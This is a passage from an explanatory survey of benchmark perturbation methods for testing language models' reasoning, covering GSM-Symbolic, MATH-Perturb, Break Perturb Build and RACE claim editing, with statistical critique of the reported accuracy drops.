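Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 questions from each template, making 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models on these sets, mostly small open models plus four from OpenAI. The prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

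Changing only the names made little difference. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, got 87% of the original questions right and 89% with new names, but 83% with new numbers and 79% with both. This fits the suspicion that some models had seen the test, since a memorised answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers do. Other models' scores hardly changed, with GPT-4o scoring 95% before and after.

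Mirzadeh and colleagues then added clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. Another takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings it to $18.

Finally, GSM-Symbolic adds clauses that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

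| Model (2024) | Original | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

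Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by far the most, and solved examples did not reliably restore it. When the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, Phi-3-medium's accuracy rose only from 29% to 30%, while that of Mistral-7B, a weaker model on the ordinary questions, rose from 16% to 63%. Copying the steps of the examples gives the right answer here, so it is surprising that the stronger model did not copy them.

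### Whether the drop exceeds sampling error

Each original score rests on only 100 questions. If a model answers each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct answers out of N has variance

N × p × (1 − p)

For Gemma2-9B's 87 out of 100, a 95% confidence interval of a standard kind, the Wilson interval, runs from 79.0% to 92.2%. The score on changed questions, 79.1%, is just inside it. (With so few questions the choice of interval matters, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred.)

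In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) compared the two scores for all 25 models and found a significant drop in only three. One model, Llama3-8B, did significantly better on the changed questions. When they took one model from each family, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of those four significant differences may be clerical errors. In the results table, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same scores and standard deviations on the changed questions, although they score 61% and 74% on the original questions. The two versions of Gemma-7B show the same pattern. Somebody probably copied one row into the other in each case.

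Mirzadeh and colleagues replied with a different test, which treats the original score as exact and asks whether the average of the 50 new sets differs from it. Most models show a significant difference on this test, but significance is much too easy to reach because an average over 50 sets is very precise. Treating an ordinary set of changed questions as the original would also produce a significant difference about three times out of four. The comparison by Ivanova and colleagues is instead too strict, because it ignores that the old and new questions share the same 100 templates.

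Mirzadeh and colleagues also reject the idea that a reasoner's answers should vary at random. They argue that someone who understands a problem will still solve it when only the names change, which Gemma2-9B did not always do. Their point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the average score fell. They concede that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

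Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and took the shared templates into account. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × changed + u

where "changed" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each template. The coefficient b₁ then measures the effect of the change itself. It was significant for eight of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues stress how few that is, but at the 5% level chance alone would produce about one. The models are related to each other, which makes the count less impressive than it looks. Still, it seems likely that changing the questions did hurt some of the small models of 2024.

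### Whether the new numbers are harder

Even if the drop in accuracy is real, harder arithmetic might explain it. In the template about Sophie's toys, the total must be at least 100 and the answer at least 85, but in the original problem they are 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the template therefore cannot produce the original problem. The larger numbers also make the problem less realistic, because a tube of 85 bouncy balls is unusual.

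They tested two small models on plain addition and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more realistic ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B, the gap was less than a point.

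Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the ranges to get enough valid versions, and argued that the arithmetic remained easy. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. But if a problem takes four equations and errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right would be 95.7% on the old questions and 93.4% on the new ones. Arithmetic would then account for roughly two of the eight points that Gemma2-9B lost.

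Długosz and colleagues measured the load of numbers in a question by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Sophie's original problem has a load of 5.1. A version with 60 blocks, 40 animals, 50 rings and a total of 300 has a load of 7.6. The numbers in the new questions are larger overall, and once Długosz and colleagues accounted for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also had the models write short Python programs, so a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop then disappeared, which suggests that the model could set up the problems but not always calculate the answers. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B showed little or no sensitivity to large numbers, and Długosz and colleagues find no explanation for the drop in these two models except patterns learned in training.

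With only 100 original questions in the sample, a modest effect could still exist but no longer be statistically significant. The new prompts also changed both the format and the arithmetic, and Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be very sensitive to format.

The added clauses raise a similar question, since every extra step is another chance to miscalculate. Ivanova and colleagues note that this alone makes accuracy fall exponentially with the number of steps. They also explain why scores varied more from set to set on the harder questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign of pattern matching. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, the variance of its score is proportional to p(1 − p), which grows as p falls towards one half.

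However, a constant error rate per step does not fit the fall in accuracy very well, because it would multiply accuracy by about the same factor for each added clause. Adding clauses one at a time, starting from an easier version with one clause removed, multiplied Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 0.94, then 0.86, then 0.61. The later clauses must have been harder than the earlier ones or have added more steps. For instance, a discount that applies only to bills above a certain amount takes both a comparison and a multiplication.

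### Whether an irrelevant clause is really irrelevant

The drop caused by irrelevant clauses is far too large to be sampling error. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for every model, but the answer key is disputed.

Some of the clauses are plainly irrelevant. One problem gives today's prices, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer key gives $60, which doesn't account for the donation. Both o1 models removed the donated items and answered $39. Their answer is probably wrong, but the word "if" makes the donation seem relevant, and people who write word problems seldom mention a quantity for no reason.

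*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the test uses new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On all 945 usable questions, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 judged the added clause to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those, the models' accuracy dropped by zero to two percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

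One accepted clause offers a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. A rejected clause says that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. Rejecting this clause was clearly right, because it changes the score.

Other rejections are more doubtful. GPT-5.5 also rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which closely resembles the clause about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. One language model may well label a clause ambiguous for the same reason that another misuses it, so the filter could remove the clauses that cause the errors the test is looking for. A second auditor, Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses and agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5, but the drop in accuracy disappeared whichever auditor was used. The result is good evidence that newer models ignore obviously irrelevant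 clauses. It leaves open how they would do on irrelevant clauses that are easy to mistake for relevant ones, if human readers confirmed the answer key.

A fairer design would pair each irrelevant clause with a relevant one, just as a good test of claims includes both changes that preserve the label and changes that flip it. For example, Oliver still has 190 kiwis if five of them are small, but only 185 if he throws five away. Ivanova and colleagues suggest another variation, which is to tell the model that some information may not matter.

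### Edits that change the method

Problems made from the same template share a solution method, so a model that has learned the method can reuse it with any numbers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore made two kinds of edit to 279 hard problems from MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. The original method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one. Both kinds change the wording only slightly, and both change the answer. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits, and a second annotator checked each one.

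In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the condition is that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, in some cases because it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

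| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Changing the numbers barely affected the strongest models of early 2025, but they lost 14 to 16 points when the method had to change. Part of that loss comes from the harder mathematics in the hard versions, not from memorised methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (about 40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (about 25%) to a method or assumption carried over from the original problem. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

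When shown the original problem with its solution, the large commercial models solved some hard versions they had previously missed but missed some they had solved, with little net gain. The worked solution provided useful mathematics but also led the models to follow it too closely.

The clearest sign of memorisation comes from a small model, MetaMath-13B, on the simple edits. Some of the problems come from the part of MATH that developers may use for training, and the others from the part reserved for testing. When the numbers changed, the model's accuracy fell from 32% to 7% on the training problems but went from 5% to 8% on the test problems. Comparing the two groups largely avoids the dispute over harder numbers, since the same annotators made the same kinds of edit to both.

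### From word problems to factual claims

The template method also works for a claim whose parts are linked by arithmetic, such as the one about the growing town. If the program picks 46,000 people for 2020 and updates the claim and the evidence to match, the rise is 15%, and the town still outgrew the country. If it picks 43,000, the rise is 7.5%, so "faster than the national 10%" becomes false. A condition can exclude awkward counts such as 45,678, which would make the rise 14.195%.

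The range of the new numbers also matters when testing claims. Changing 50,000 to 46,000 makes the division slightly harder, and a drop in accuracy may reflect only that. Comparing a changed claim with an unchanged one of similar arithmetic difficulty, or giving the model a calculator, helps to show whether the harder arithmetic caused the drop.

News claims differ from word problems in other ways. The number of toys Sophie's nephew has is invented, so a tester can change it to any sensible number, but a model may have memorised a real town's population. A word problem also contains every fact needed for the answer, while a news claim depends on documents that may contradict each other, define their terms differently, or repeat the old figure in a paragraph the tester forgot to change. The correct formula for a news claim may also be unclear. If the town absorbed a neighbouring village in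 2015, readers may disagree about whether the villagers count as growth, and no condition in a template can settle which reading is right.

Irrelevant information also plays a different role in word problems than in evidence for factual claims. A pupil can reasonably assume that every number in a word problem has a purpose, whereas checking a claim against a long news article ordinarily involves picking out the relevant sentences. The large drops of 2024 may be due in good part to the conventions of school mathematics, so they are a poor guide to how models handle distractors in evidence. A test of factual claims would have to measure that separately. It would also have to change more than the numbers, for example by editing a question's list of steps, to show whether a model detects that the reasoning itself has to change.

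## Changing the steps of a question: Break, Perturb, Build

In 2021, Geva and colleagues published *Break, Perturb, Build*, the first complete method for automatically editing a question's steps. Their program splits a question into steps, changes one, writes a new question from the result, and works out the new answer. The passage stays the same, so a model has to combine the same facts in a different way.

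These stages are easier to follow with an invented passage: "In May, the North Museum had 1,200 visitors, 300 of them children, and the South Museum had 850. The North Museum opened in 1901 and the South Museum in 1926. Both have a café."

### From a question to steps and back

The format for the steps comes from Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, who call it Question Decomposition Meaning Representation, or QDMR. In this format, "How many people visited the two museums in May?" becomes:

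1. the number of visitors to the North Museum in May
2. the number of visitors to the South Museum in May
3. the sum of #1 and #2

Here "#1" stands for the answer to step 1, so the references link the steps as the arrows do in the town example. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing. Wolfson and colleagues had crowdworkers split 83,978 questions from ten existing collections into steps. They found 97.4% of the decompositions they checked to be correct, but the parser they trained on this data got only 54% right.

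Geva and colleagues trained one model to turn questions into steps and another to turn steps back into questions. Editing the steps needs no language model, because a rule can find a step marked as a sum and change it to a difference. The first model, their parser, was much better than the early parser. In a sample of finished questions from two of their three collections, it represented the original reasoning correctly at least 82% of the time.

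### The six rules

| Rule | Original question | Changed question | Source of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a yes/no comparison | How many people visited the North Museum? (1,200) | Did more than 1,000 people visit the North Museum? (yes) | The old answer |
| Change the last step | Which museum opened first? (North) | How many years apart did the museums open? (25) | A model reads the passage |
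| Flip an arithmetic operation | How many people visited the two museums? (2,050) | How many more people visited the North Museum than the South? (350) | The old answer and the numbers in the passage |
| Flip a Boolean operation | Do both museums have a café? (yes) | Does neither museum have a café? (no) | The old answer, if it was "yes" |
| Flip a comparison | Which museum had more visitors? (North) | Which museum had fewer visitors? (South) | The old answer and the two options |
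| Remove a step | How many of the North Museum's visitors were children? (300) | How many visitors did the North Museum have? (1,200) | A model reads the passage |

The rule for Boolean operations works in only one direction. If both museums have a café, it is false that neither has one. But if the answer to "Do both museums have a café?" is "no", we can't tell whether one museum has a café or neither does.

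When the old answer doesn't help, the program works through the new steps in order. A reading model trained on simpler questions looks up facts in the passage, and ordinary code does the arithmetic and comparisons. The program needs the reading model because the decompositions don't include correct answers for the intermediate steps, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out. The program discards the item if a step produces the wrong kind of answer, such as a name where the next step needs a number, or if the final answer is longer than eight words.

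None of the rules replaces one name with another, a change that often leaves a question with no answer. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) made such replacements in multi-step questions about Freebase, a large database of facts. In one collection, 45.6% of the new questions had no answer, because no chain of facts in the database led from the new name to a valid answer.

### Turning a sum into a difference

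The arithmetic rule has to recover information that the collection never recorded. The answer key says that 2,050 people visited the two museums, but not which numbers in the passage produced that total. The program therefore looks for a pair of numbers that adds up to 2,050, finds 1,200 and 850, and subtracts:

1,200 + 850 = 2,050, so the new answer is 1,200 − 850 = 350

Suppose the passage also says that the museum shops sold 1,500 postcards and 550 posters. These numbers also add up to 2,050, but their difference is 950. The program cannot determine which pair the question was about, so Geva and colleagues discard any item with more than one matching pair.

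They also discard items whose original answer is below 10, because a small answer may come from counting. If a match report describes three goals in the first half and two in the second, the total is 5, but the numbers 3 and 2 may not appear in the report. An unrelated pair of numbers that happens to give 5, such as a shirt number and a minute of play, would lead to a wrong answer key.

### Scoring an answer that nobody knows

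Even without a new answer, a tester may know something about it. Geva and colleagues call this an answer constraint, and use four kinds: the answer must be a number, it must be "yes" or "no", it must be at least as large as the old answer, or it must be no larger. The last two follow from a simple fact about any two numbers x and y that are not negative:

|x − y| ≤ x + y

In the postcard example, the program cannot determine whether the answer is 350 or 950. But neither exceeds 2,050, so a model that answers 2,400 is certainly wrong. A model gets one point for satisfying the constraint and none for violating it.

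Constraints of this kind can expose an error, but an answer that satisfies them may still be wrong. A model that ignores the edit and repeats 2,050 satisfies the constraint, because the rule allows the two answers to be equal. So limits on size miss the mistake that a perturbation should reveal. Constraints on the type of answer catch it more often. If "Which museum opened first?" becomes "How many years apart did they open?", a model that repeats "North" fails because the new answer must be a number.

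Of the 3,323 constraints for one collection, 2,398 require only that the answer be a number. Others limit its size. UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model, met 83% of the upper limits but only 67% of the lower ones, which suggests that it tended to give small numbers.

### How many questions the rules produce, and how many are valid

Geva and colleagues applied the program to three collections of questions based on Wikipedia. DROP mainly tests counting and arithmetic within a passage, HotpotQA questions connect two articles, and IIRC questions require information from other pages in addition to the given paragraph. The program made at least one new question for 63.5% of the original questions in DROP, 70.2% in HotpotQA and 45.1% in IIRC.

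Three crowdworkers then judged each question in a sample. By majority vote, 85% of the questions were valid for DROP, 89% for HotpotQA and 90.3% for IIRC. The share of valid questions varied a lot between the rules. Checking a question took a median of 31 seconds, about a tenth of the time needed to write one by hand.

| Rule | Questions from DROP | Valid | Questions from HotpotQA | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
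| Append a yes/no comparison | 56,205 | 97.2% | 2,754 | 98.0% |
| Change the last step | 85 | 55.1% | 408 | 84.5% |
| Flip an arithmetic operation | 390 | 79.6% | – | – |
| Flip a Boolean operation | – | – | 127 | 97.6% |
| Flip a comparison | 1,126 | 90.2% | 362 | 88.5% |
| Remove a step | 3,425 | 82.4% | 3,777 | 85.8% |

Appended comparisons make up 92% of the new DROP questions but only 21% of the sample that the crowdworkers checked. If each rule's validity rate is the same outside the sample, about 96% of all the new questions are valid, but only about 83% of those from the other rules are. The questions from the other rules are more interesting, since an appended comparison keeps all of the original steps and adds an easy one.

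The same imbalance obscures how many of the reference answers came from a model. The reading model produced only 5.8% of the answers for DROP overall, but about 70% when the appended comparisons are excluded, because almost all of its answers belong to questions with a changed last step or a removed step.

Most of the invalid questions must have come from errors made after parsing, when the program wrote the question or worked out its answer. For DROP and HotpotQA, the parse was correct for 82% or 83% of the invalid questions in the sample, compared with 90% to 93% of the valid ones.

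### What the models of 2020 did

Geva and colleagues tested three reading models from 2020, all far smaller than current language models, after training them on each collection. They gave the models only gold evidence. The F1 score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, from 0 for none to 100 for an exact match. As with contrast sets, consistency counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly.

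| Model | Collection | F1, original questions | F1, changed questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASE | DROP | 83.5 | 54.8 | 35.7% |
| TASE | IIRC | 69.9 | 33.7 | 24.3% |
| READER | HotpotQA | 82.2 | 49.9 | 43.1% |
| UnifiedQA | DROP | 33.9 | 8.1 | 5.1% |
| UnifiedQA | HotpotQA | 74.7 | 61.9 | 40.2% |
| UnifiedQA | IIRC | 50.2 | 20.4 | 28.6% |

The scores fell by 13 to 36 points, and they still fell in most cases when only the questions approved by crowdworkers counted. But some of the drops have little to do with reasoning. DROP has no yes/no questions, so a model trained on it gets no practice in answering "yes" or "no". When Geva and colleagues drew a sample with far fewer appended comparisons, UnifiedQA scored 26.9 instead of 8.1. The mix of questions therefore accounts for 19 of the 26 points it lost. (TASE did not have to answer the yes/no questions from DROP.)

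Consistency also depends on how many versions each question has. A DROP question and its changed versions form a set of 11 on average, compared with 2.6 for HotpotQA. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly, it would be consistent on about 31% of the DROP sets and 76% of the HotpotQA sets.

READER lost 80 to 90 points on the yes/no questions in HotpotQA, including those in which "both" became "neither", and did worse than guessing. When the program derives the answer to a "neither" question from the old answer, the result is always "no", so a model that keeps answering "yes" drops from full marks to zero. A model that always answers "no" would get full marks on the changed questions, just as one that always answers "false" would in *NumPert*, where every flip went from true to false.

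The results for questions with a step removed are harder to interpret. TASE scored almost 50 points lower on these DROP questions than on the originals, although they require fewer steps. Geva and colleagues conclude that it struggles with the intermediate steps of questions it can otherwise answer, which would suggest that it uses a shortcut to answer the full questions. Yet READER and UnifiedQA did well on such questions. HotpotQA's training data includes single-step questions, which may have helped READER, so TASE may simply have lacked training on them.

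Training on questions made by the same rules raised READER's score on the changed questions from 50 to 82 and barely affected its score on the originals. This training did not help with edits that people had written. TASE's score on the contrast set that Gardner and colleagues made for DROP went from 60.4 to 61.1, which is not a significant change. As with the models trained on altered numbers, most of the improvement was specific to the way the test was made.

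### The same recipe with language models

A tester no longer has to train a parser, because a language model can write the steps. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this for collections that lack them. A language model can also make the edits. In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2024), GPT-4 receives a separate prompt for each kind of change, such as removing a constraint or asking a different question. This allows many more edits than six rules do, but the edits may now contain mistakes.

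*DARG* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to turn a word problem into a graph of calculations, makes the graph longer or wider by rule, and uses GPT-4 Turbo again to write the new problem. The model's first graphs were often wrong, so a program computes the answer from each graph and has the model make another until the result matches the answer key. Claude 3 Opus solved 95% of the original problems, but its accuracy fell by more than half when the longest chain of calculations grew by four steps.

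A matching answer does not prove that the graph is right. A graph that adds the postcards to the posters also gives 2,050, and it gives a wrong answer only when the number of visitors changes. Asking repeatedly until the answer matches makes such accidental matches more likely. *CPU-ARC* (2026) includes a similar check in a test of stored solutions, but its judges also confirm that the question's structure is unchanged and that the new values are within their valid ranges.

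*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2021 program. It represents each word problem as a short Python script. A problem might describe a farmer who has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, and the script returns $18. One kind of edit keeps this text and adds a sentence such as "Suppose she had baked six into muffins instead". The script overrides that one value and recalculates everything that depends on it, as in Pearl's account of counterfactuals, and the answer becomes $14.

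GPT-4o writes the added sentence, then translates the whole problem back into code as a check. A problem stays in the test only if the new code gives the expected answer. Xu and colleagues read about 50 problems of each kind and found at most 6.7% invalid, compared with 15% in the checked sample of DROP questions from 2021. The difference is partly because running code on a self-contained word problem is easier to get right than having a model read a passage.

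Most of the GPT, Llama and Phi models tested solved about 95% of the original problems. Their scores fell by around 10 points when only the numbers changed, and by more when an added sentence revised an earlier statement. OpenAI's o1 held up better than the others. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a weak guide to how models from late 2026 would perform.

Editing a question's steps can also change how hard it is. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) finds this effect and discards any rewritten question whose graph of steps differs from the original's. Xu and colleagues account for it by comparing questions with equal numbers of steps. Models did worse on revised problems with three steps than on original ones with seven, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the drop. But the revised problems also require the reader to notice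 which earlier statement no longer holds.

Two more recent papers add what the 2021 program lacked. *Omanic* (2026) contains 967 four-step questions with a human-checked answer for every step, so a tester could remove the later steps and already have the correct answer to the shortened question. *CRiT-QA* (2026) uses language models to change the facts, instead of the operations, along a chain.

In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) test models without an answer key. They ask a model a whole question, then ask it the same question in two steps, and compare the answers. For HotpotQA and DROP, they take the steps from the 2020 collection of decompositions. Across 12 models and four collections, models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94. Some correlation is inevitable because two correct answers always agree.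 Like an answer constraint, the comparison can reveal an error, but it misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

### Applying the rules to claims

The rules could also edit claims, as long as the claims do not state their intermediate results. Changing "faster" to "slower" in the original town claim gives "a rise of 25%, slower than the national 10%", which a reader can reject without any evidence. The same change also makes the shorter claim "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew faster than the country" false, but a reader needs both census counts and the national rate to find that out.

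## Writing false versions of multi-step claims: RACE

Many multi-step claims are chains of descriptions, with no comparison to reverse as there was in the claim about the town. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) presents RACE (rationale-sensitive counterfactual generation), a method for writing false versions of such claims. RACE edits the evidence first and then has a language model write a new claim from the edited evidence. It was built to make training data, and its labels are not reliable enough for a test.

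### The fact that the claim leaves out

The main example is the three-article version of HoVer's claim about the Ford Fusion. The claim refers to Patrick Carpentier only as the 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year. One passage confirms that the car came out for model year 2006, another reports that Carpentier drove it in NASCAR, and a third names him as the 1997 Rookie of the Year. His name, which the claim leaves out, links the last two passages.

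This hidden link makes simple edits go wrong:

| Edit | Result | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change 2006 to 2008 in the claim | The first passage contradicts the claim | Refuted, but by one passage alone |
| Change 1997 to 1998 in the claim | No passage names the 1998 rookie | Not enough information |
| Rename Carpentier in the second passage only | No passage says what the rookie drove | Not enough information |
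| Rename Carpentier in both passages | The rookie still drives a Ford Fusion | Supported |

None of these edits produces a false claim that a reader can reject only by following the whole chain. Giving Carpentier a different car in the second passage comes closer, because the reader has to work out who the rookie was. But even then the claim is false only if a driver uses one model of car at a time.

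### Altered claims in HoVer

Jiang and colleagues altered the claims and left the evidence alone. They used five kinds of change:

| Change | Made by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | Crowdworkers | "appeared in" becomes "starred in" |
| More general | Crowdworkers | "in 1907" becomes "in the early 1900s" |
| Negation | Crowdworkers | "true creature" becomes "imaginary creature" |
| New word | BERT | "songwriter" becomes "producer" |
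| New name | Software | "American film director" becomes "Danish film director" |

The new words came from BERT because people kept using the same small vocabulary. A model can learn that "not" usually signals a false claim, so the collection includes only some of the negated claims, and 60% of those contain no explicit negation word.

Five crowdworkers judged each altered claim against the evidence, and Jiang and colleagues kept the claim if at least three agreed. Basing the verdict on these judgments rather than on the kind of change catches changes that leave a claim true, such as replacing "captain" with "leader".

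Some poor claims still got through. In a list of a film director's credits, the software replaced the film *Marmaduke* with "Steve Jaggi", a person's name, and *Showtime* with the New York Times. A reader can reject both claims without any evidence. The verdicts are also not always consistent. One claim counts as not supported because it says the actor Roger Yuan "starred in" a film in which, according to the evidence, he only appeared. A longer claim that he starred in both that film and another one counts as supported.

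HoVer merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into one verdict, "not supported", which covers altered claims that the evidence neither supports nor clearly refutes. *LLMpedia* (2026) keeps the two apart by instructing the language model that acts as judge to answer "refuted" only if the evidence positively contradicts the claim. Without that rule, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as refutation and labels too many claims false.

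Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, removed 19 of 300 HoVer claims as ambiguous. More ambiguous claims may remain, because they read only those on which language models had disagreed with the label. On the other 281, OpenAI's o1 scored 85.3 on a 100-point scale that is close to accuracy when the two verdicts are about equally common. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, scored 74.9.

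### The four stages of RACE

RACE starts from a claim *c*, its evidence *E* and a verdict, which is either "supported" or "refuted".

1. **Explain.** A separate model marks the sentences and words in the evidence that carry the verdict. In the racing example, these include the model year, the rookie title and Carpentier's name.
2. **Edit.** If the claim is true, a program changes the marked names, dates and numbers to produce edited evidence *E′*. Places, dates and numbers get replacements from elsewhere in the collection, while people and organisations trade places within the same item. Each change applies to every passage, so a name that links two passages before the edit still has a counterpart that links them afterwards. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, then compares the original claim with *E′*, and the program keeps *E′* only if RoBERTa answers "refuted".
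3. **Generate.** A language model such as T5 writes ten candidate claims. Zhu and colleagues had trained it to write true claims from evidence, using another Wikipedia-based collection called FEVEROUS. Each candidate must mention at least one marked item from every passage. RoBERTa compares the candidates with the original evidence and rejects any whose verdict has not changed.
4. **Filter.** The program scores each remaining candidate on how close it is in meaning to the original claim and how many names the two share. It keeps the candidate with the highest total.

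If the original claim is false, the program skips the editing stage and T5 writes a true claim from the unchanged evidence. This avoids a difficulty that Aarnes and Setty met in *NumPert*, where making a false claim true would have required correcting every error in it.

The method produces three kinds of new pair:

| Original claim | New pair | New label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
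| Supported | Original claim *c* with edited evidence *E′* | Refuted | RoBERTa answers "refuted" |
| Supported | New claim *c′*, written from *E′*, with original evidence *E* | Refuted | *c′* describes the edited facts, and RoBERTa's verdict has changed |
| Refuted | New claim *c′*, written from *E*, with original evidence *E* | Supported | *c′* describes the original facts, and RoBERTa's verdict has changed |

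The version of RACE with the smaller T5 model, T5-base, produced 8,746 new claims from the 18,171 claims in HoVer's training set. Only 3,511 of the 11,023 supported claims yielded usable edited evidence.

### Consistent names, inconsistent facts

One original claim is about a 1994 British romantic comedy in which Charlotte Coleman played a character called Scarlett. The hidden link is the film's title, *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. RACE rotated six names in all three passages, so that the songwriter Reg Presley became the actress and Coleman became the character, and the chain stayed intact.

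The new dates, however, contradict each other. RACE moved the film from 1994 to 1948 and the actress's birth from 1968 to 1987, so she now appears in a film made 39 years before she was born. The consistency rule covers repeated mentions of the same name or date, but not different dates that constrain each other. The town example has the same problem with its two population counts and growth rate.

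T5 then wrote a claim about a 1948 British romantic comedy, directed by Marmalade Atkins, in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. RACE pairs this claim with the original evidence and labels it "refuted". Strictly speaking, the verdict should be "not enough information", since the original passages don't rule out another comedy from 1948.

Another example concerns Bruce Geller, who developed the television series *Mannix* and died in 1978. In the edited evidence, the developer is William Link, who died in 1977. The new claim puts the death in 1877, apparently because T5 miscopied the year. The label "refuted" is still correct for the original evidence, but only because 1877 is wrong there too. The claim is also implausible without any evidence, because it says the executive producer of a television series died in 1877.

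### Checks on the new claims

Zhu and colleagues compared RACE with several other ways of altering claims. EDA makes random changes to words, CrossAug is designed for claims that need one passage, and Polyjuice is a general rewriting model, which they set to negate claims. They also prompted GPT-3 and ChatGPT with instructions and one worked example.

A RoBERTa model trained on HoVer classified 95% of RACE's new claims as reversing the verdict, compared with 61% for Polyjuice, 42% for ChatGPT, 40% for GPT-3 and 31% for CrossAug. But RACE had already used a similar RoBERTa model to discard claims that did not reverse the verdict. Before that step the figure was 84%, which is the fairer comparison and still the highest.

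The prompt may have limited the two large models. Its worked example changes a historian's nationality and date of birth, and in the romantic comedy claim ChatGPT likewise only changed "British" to "American". Both models date from 2022 or early 2023, so their results are a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 could write.

Three postgraduate students also used scales from 1 to 5 to rate claims made from 60 original items. RACE did best, particularly on variety of wording. The students' agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These ratings do not show what share of the labels is correct.

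### The effect on trained verifiers

Zhu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to verify claims, with and without the new data. The table gives its accuracy on nine collections. I added the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.

| Test collection (claims) | More common verdict | HoVer only | With ChatGPT's claims | With RACE, T5-base | With RACE, T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
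| HoVer (4,000) | 50.0% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| FEVER (13,332) | 50.0% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| FEVEROUS (7,389) | 52.9% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| PolitiHop, politics (119) | 82.4% | 48.7% | 44.5% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| SciFact, science (188) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 62.8% |
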